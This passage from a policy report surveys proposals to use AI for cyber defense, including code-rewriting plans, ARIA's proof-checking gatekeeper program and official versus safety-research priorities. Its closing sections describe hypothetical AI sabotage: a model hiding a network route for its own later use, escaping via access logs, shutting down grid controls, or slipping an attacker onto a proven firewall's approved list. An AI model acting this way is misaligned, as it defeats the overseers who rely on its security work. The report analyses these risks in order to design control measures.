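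Ten months later, Executive Order 14409 addressed early access and help for small operators but provided no new money. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists criticizes the order's process for choosing "trusted partners," noting that the title has no established criteria, and recommends that NIST publish some.

*The Great Refactor* (Institute for Progress, 2025) proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust, a memory-safe language, before 2030, for $100 million. CISA had already suggested using AI to translate old code into memory-safe languages. The proposal cites estimates that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from memory errors, so a rewrite could remove most vulnerabilities without anyone having to find them.

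The budget comes to $1 a line. Wallach (2026), who manages DARPA's research on such translation, quoted an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The plan therefore depends on AI cutting the cost by about 99.9%. The institute expects the main limit to be the time people have to review the new code, and most of its budget is for staff.

The institute estimates that the rewrite would save $2 billion. It assumes that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of them, and that each exploited one costs another $4.8 million. The average cost per vulnerability is therefore $3,000 + 0.005 × $4.8 million = $27,000. Since 70% of vulnerabilities involve memory errors, saving $2 billion requires about 106,000 vulnerabilities in the original code, or roughly one per thousand lines. If the true rate were a fifth of that, the project would still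 save four times its budget. But it saves nothing until operators install the new software, which the institute acknowledges it can't ensure.

**Security Level 5.** The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* is about protecting AI itself. A model's "weights" are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Level 5 would protect the weights even from the most capable governments. The proposal includes tasks for the NSA, CISA and DARPA, and a secure data center that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Most of this would fall under NIST's "Secure" category rather than "Defend".

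The institute prefers general models for finding flaws and rewriting code. In a note to *The Great Refactor*, it argues against spending heavily on elaborate software for specialized translation, because general models will probably solve more of the problem as they improve. General coding agents have since succeeded at repairing flaws, which supports this prediction.

### Successors and funding in 2026

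In January 2026 the Institute for Progress asked for a new round of proposals, using much the same test. Its cyber defense ideas included secure computing clusters for AI, tamper-proof hardware, better-protected robots, and tests that would train models to prove software correct. It also asked for tools to negotiate agreements, check facts and verify what an AI data center is running. These tools resemble Forethought's items, so the two lists overlap more than they did in 2025.

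Some of the older ideas have received funding. Herbie Bradley, who wrote *The Great Refactor*, has grants to explore founding a nonprofit to carry out its proposal. For tools that improve reasoning, a grantmaker's *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* offered $100,000 to $1 million per project. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes more than 50 participants, including AI companies and national security leaders, who are planning how to protect frontier models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set requirements for that protection.

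Governments are also paying to have software rewritten. DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR, a program to automate the translation of C into Rust. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), one of the projects TRACTOR backs also aims to make the translated code suitable for formal verification.

### Safeguarded AI, a state-funded safety design

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, is spending £59 million on formal verification with AI, according to the program page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the program's first director. His original design, from early 2024, used a "gatekeeper" to decide what a powerful AI could do. For an electricity grid, it would have worked roughly like this:

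1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
2. An AI proposes a way to control the grid, with a proof that it meets the requirement.
3. A small conventional program checks the proof.
4. The gatekeeper allows the AI's controller to run only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way. The plan included money for a team to develop specialized AI for the job. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the agency had canceled that part because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

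Nora Ammann, now the director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She wants to make society more resilient to advanced AI instead of controlling how everyone deploys it. ARIA moved the £18 million for specialized AI into tools that any model could use. It also canceled a planned funding round on physical systems and chose cybersecurity instead, but let existing projects finish, including one on medicine supply chains.

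The main cybersecurity effort is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue" teams to build important software with proofs of its security, and an independent "red" team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams would build for six weeks, the red team would attack for one, and everyone would review the results in the last. Possible targets include software that protects infrastructure networks and software that runs AI models. Dalrymple's favorite example was a firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

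Without AI, such proofs are extremely slow. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, proving the 100 million lines in *The Great Refactor* correct would take about 290,000 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general models wrote provably correct programs for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the programming language. Models have improved greatly since then.

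Proofs can't stop every attack, however. ARIA attributes only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to "pure cyber" methods, which exclude tricks such as phishing, so even perfectly verified software would leave more than half of that cost.

The first projects were due to start on September 1, 2026, and finish by the end of November 2027. ARIA has since archived the call and now reviews new applications in quarterly batches, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. The program ends in 2027, so its lasting value depends on whether companies and infrastructure operators adopt the tools.

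### The official and safety lists side by side

The table gives the furthest stage that each use has reached, and "absent" means only that the use does not appear in public texts. Forethought and Carlsmith discuss cybersecurity in general terms, so they get credit for a specific job only if they name it. NSM-25 is no longer in force, but it shows what a government was willing to order.

| Use | US documents and trials | British documents and trials | Allied guidance, 2025–26 | Forethought | Carlsmith | *The Launch Sequence* |
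|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Tested: CISA, DARPA | Tested: GC3, AISI | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Patching | Tested: DARPA | Mentioned: Cyber Shield | Mentioned, for ranking updates | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Detecting intrusions | Funded: CISA's traffic monitor | Mentioned: Cyber Shield | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned, for rogue AI | Mentioned |
| Responding to attacks | Mentioned: NIST, Department of Energy | Mentioned: Cyber Shield | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
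| Operating infrastructure | Mentioned: DHS, Department of Energy | Funded: Safeguarded AI | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rewriting or proving software | Funded: DARPA | Funded: Safeguarded AI | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Funded, at an early stage |
| Protecting model weights | Ordered: NSPM-11 | Mentioned: Safeguarded AI | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Biosecurity screening or monitoring | Ordered: NSM-25 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
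| Alignment research | Ordered: NSM-25 | Funded: AISI | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Checking international agreements | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Tools for collective reasoning | Absent | Mentioned: Safeguarded AI | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned in 2026 |

In the row on alignment research, the official entries are for research on AI safety in general, while Forethought and Carlsmith want AI to do much of the work.

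Some supporters of formal verification think Forethought is closer to their view than the table suggests. In *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, Dougherty (2025) wrote that the group needed only "a little nudging" to endorse that view.

### Why the lists differ

Many of the gaps are due to agencies' legal mandates. A CISA official would struggle to justify a project on AI for philosophy. AISI and ARIA have broader research roles, and they fund work much closer to what is on the safety researchers' lists.

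But mandates don't explain what presidents leave out. A president can deal with treaties as well as networks, yet the public text of NSM-25, which covered biosecurity in detail, ordered no AI tools for checking compliance with agreements. A broad mandate also doesn't guarantee a broad list, since Cyber Shield covers only familiar security jobs.

Time horizon also explains only part of the difference. CISA gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, while Carlsmith is planning for AI systems that didn't exist when he wrote. But GCHQ's target implies a working Cyber Shield in 2031, later than the 2030 goal for *The Great Refactor*, and Operation Patchlight asked for its first $100 million within months. If time horizon were the main cause, Patchlight should resemble an official plan less than Cyber Shield does, but both are mostly about finding and fixing flaws.

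The best explanation for the difference is that AI safety researchers regard AI itself as a possible adversary. Most official documents are about criminals and foreign governments that use AI. Carlsmith also worries about an AI system that acts against everyone, including its developer.

To stop a thief from stealing model weights, an AI company can have its best model check the access logs for intruders. If the model itself might be trying to escape, the company needs a different system, or a person, to check the logs. It also has reason to want agreements to slow AI development and more alignment research, because better security may not contain a system that is more capable than the people who designed that security.

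This explanation also accounts for differences among the safety lists. Operation Patchlight and *The Great Refactor* are mainly about human attackers, and they resemble the official lists most closely.

Britain is an important exception. Its October 2026 measures cover AI systems that escape human control. Ammann asks whether the program should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Cyber Shield would still give AI agents the power to change live systems. British officials treat AI as a possible adversary in their emergency planning, but this has had little visible effect on how they want to use it for defense.

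### Frontier models or narrow tools

Safety researchers disagree about whether defenders should rely on frontier models at all. Carlsmith's main argument for using them is that AI companies will use AI to build more capable AI, so safety work will fall behind if it still depends on human labor. He writes that refusing AI's help now would mean "giving up pre-emptively on the most powerful tool in the toolbox".

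The same reasoning applies to cyber defense, since only the strongest models found the long chains of weaknesses in AISI's tests. Dalrymple's decision to stop funding specialized AI also supports Carlsmith on what frontier models can do, but not on whether people can trust them. Carlsmith made the argument months before he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which sells such models.

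The opposing camp worries first about the danger of the models themselves. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the current path has "a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction". According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders want people to enhance human intelligence before trying to solve alignment, which would probably require a long pause in AI development. Others he quotes see an "ordering error" in his approach, because people would have to solve alignment before they could safely use AI to help solve it.

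These critics are mainly arguing against frontier AI, but their concerns also make the best case for narrow tools. Carlsmith himself lists three serious objections to his strategy, and each has a counterpart in a power company's defenses:

- People may be unable to judge the work. A model reports 40 ways into the company's network, and nobody can tell whether it missed a 41st.
- The model may sabotage the work. It could leave out the one route that it might want to use later.
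- A model that is useful enough may also be dangerous. With enough access to repair the grid's control systems, it could shut them down.

A purpose-built detector that monitors pump readings may miss an attack by mistake but can't do so deliberately. It also can't read the pump controller's code or discover a new kind of attack, so the company would be safer from its own tool but less protected against outsiders.

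ARIA argues in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A model trying to sabotage a firewall could refuse to produce a proof, but it couldn't get a false one accepted unless the checker had a flaw.

People still have to check what the model has proved. Suppose the firewall must block every computer outside an approved list. A correct proof that it does so won't keep an attacker out if the model has put the attacker's computer on that list.

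The method also works only for jobs with a precise definition of success. An engineer can specify which messages a firewall should block, but nobody can prove from the logs alone that a clerk's 3 a.m. login is innocent. Defenders who use a frontier model to detect and respond to attacks still have to rely partly on its judgment or limit what it can do when that judgment is wrong.
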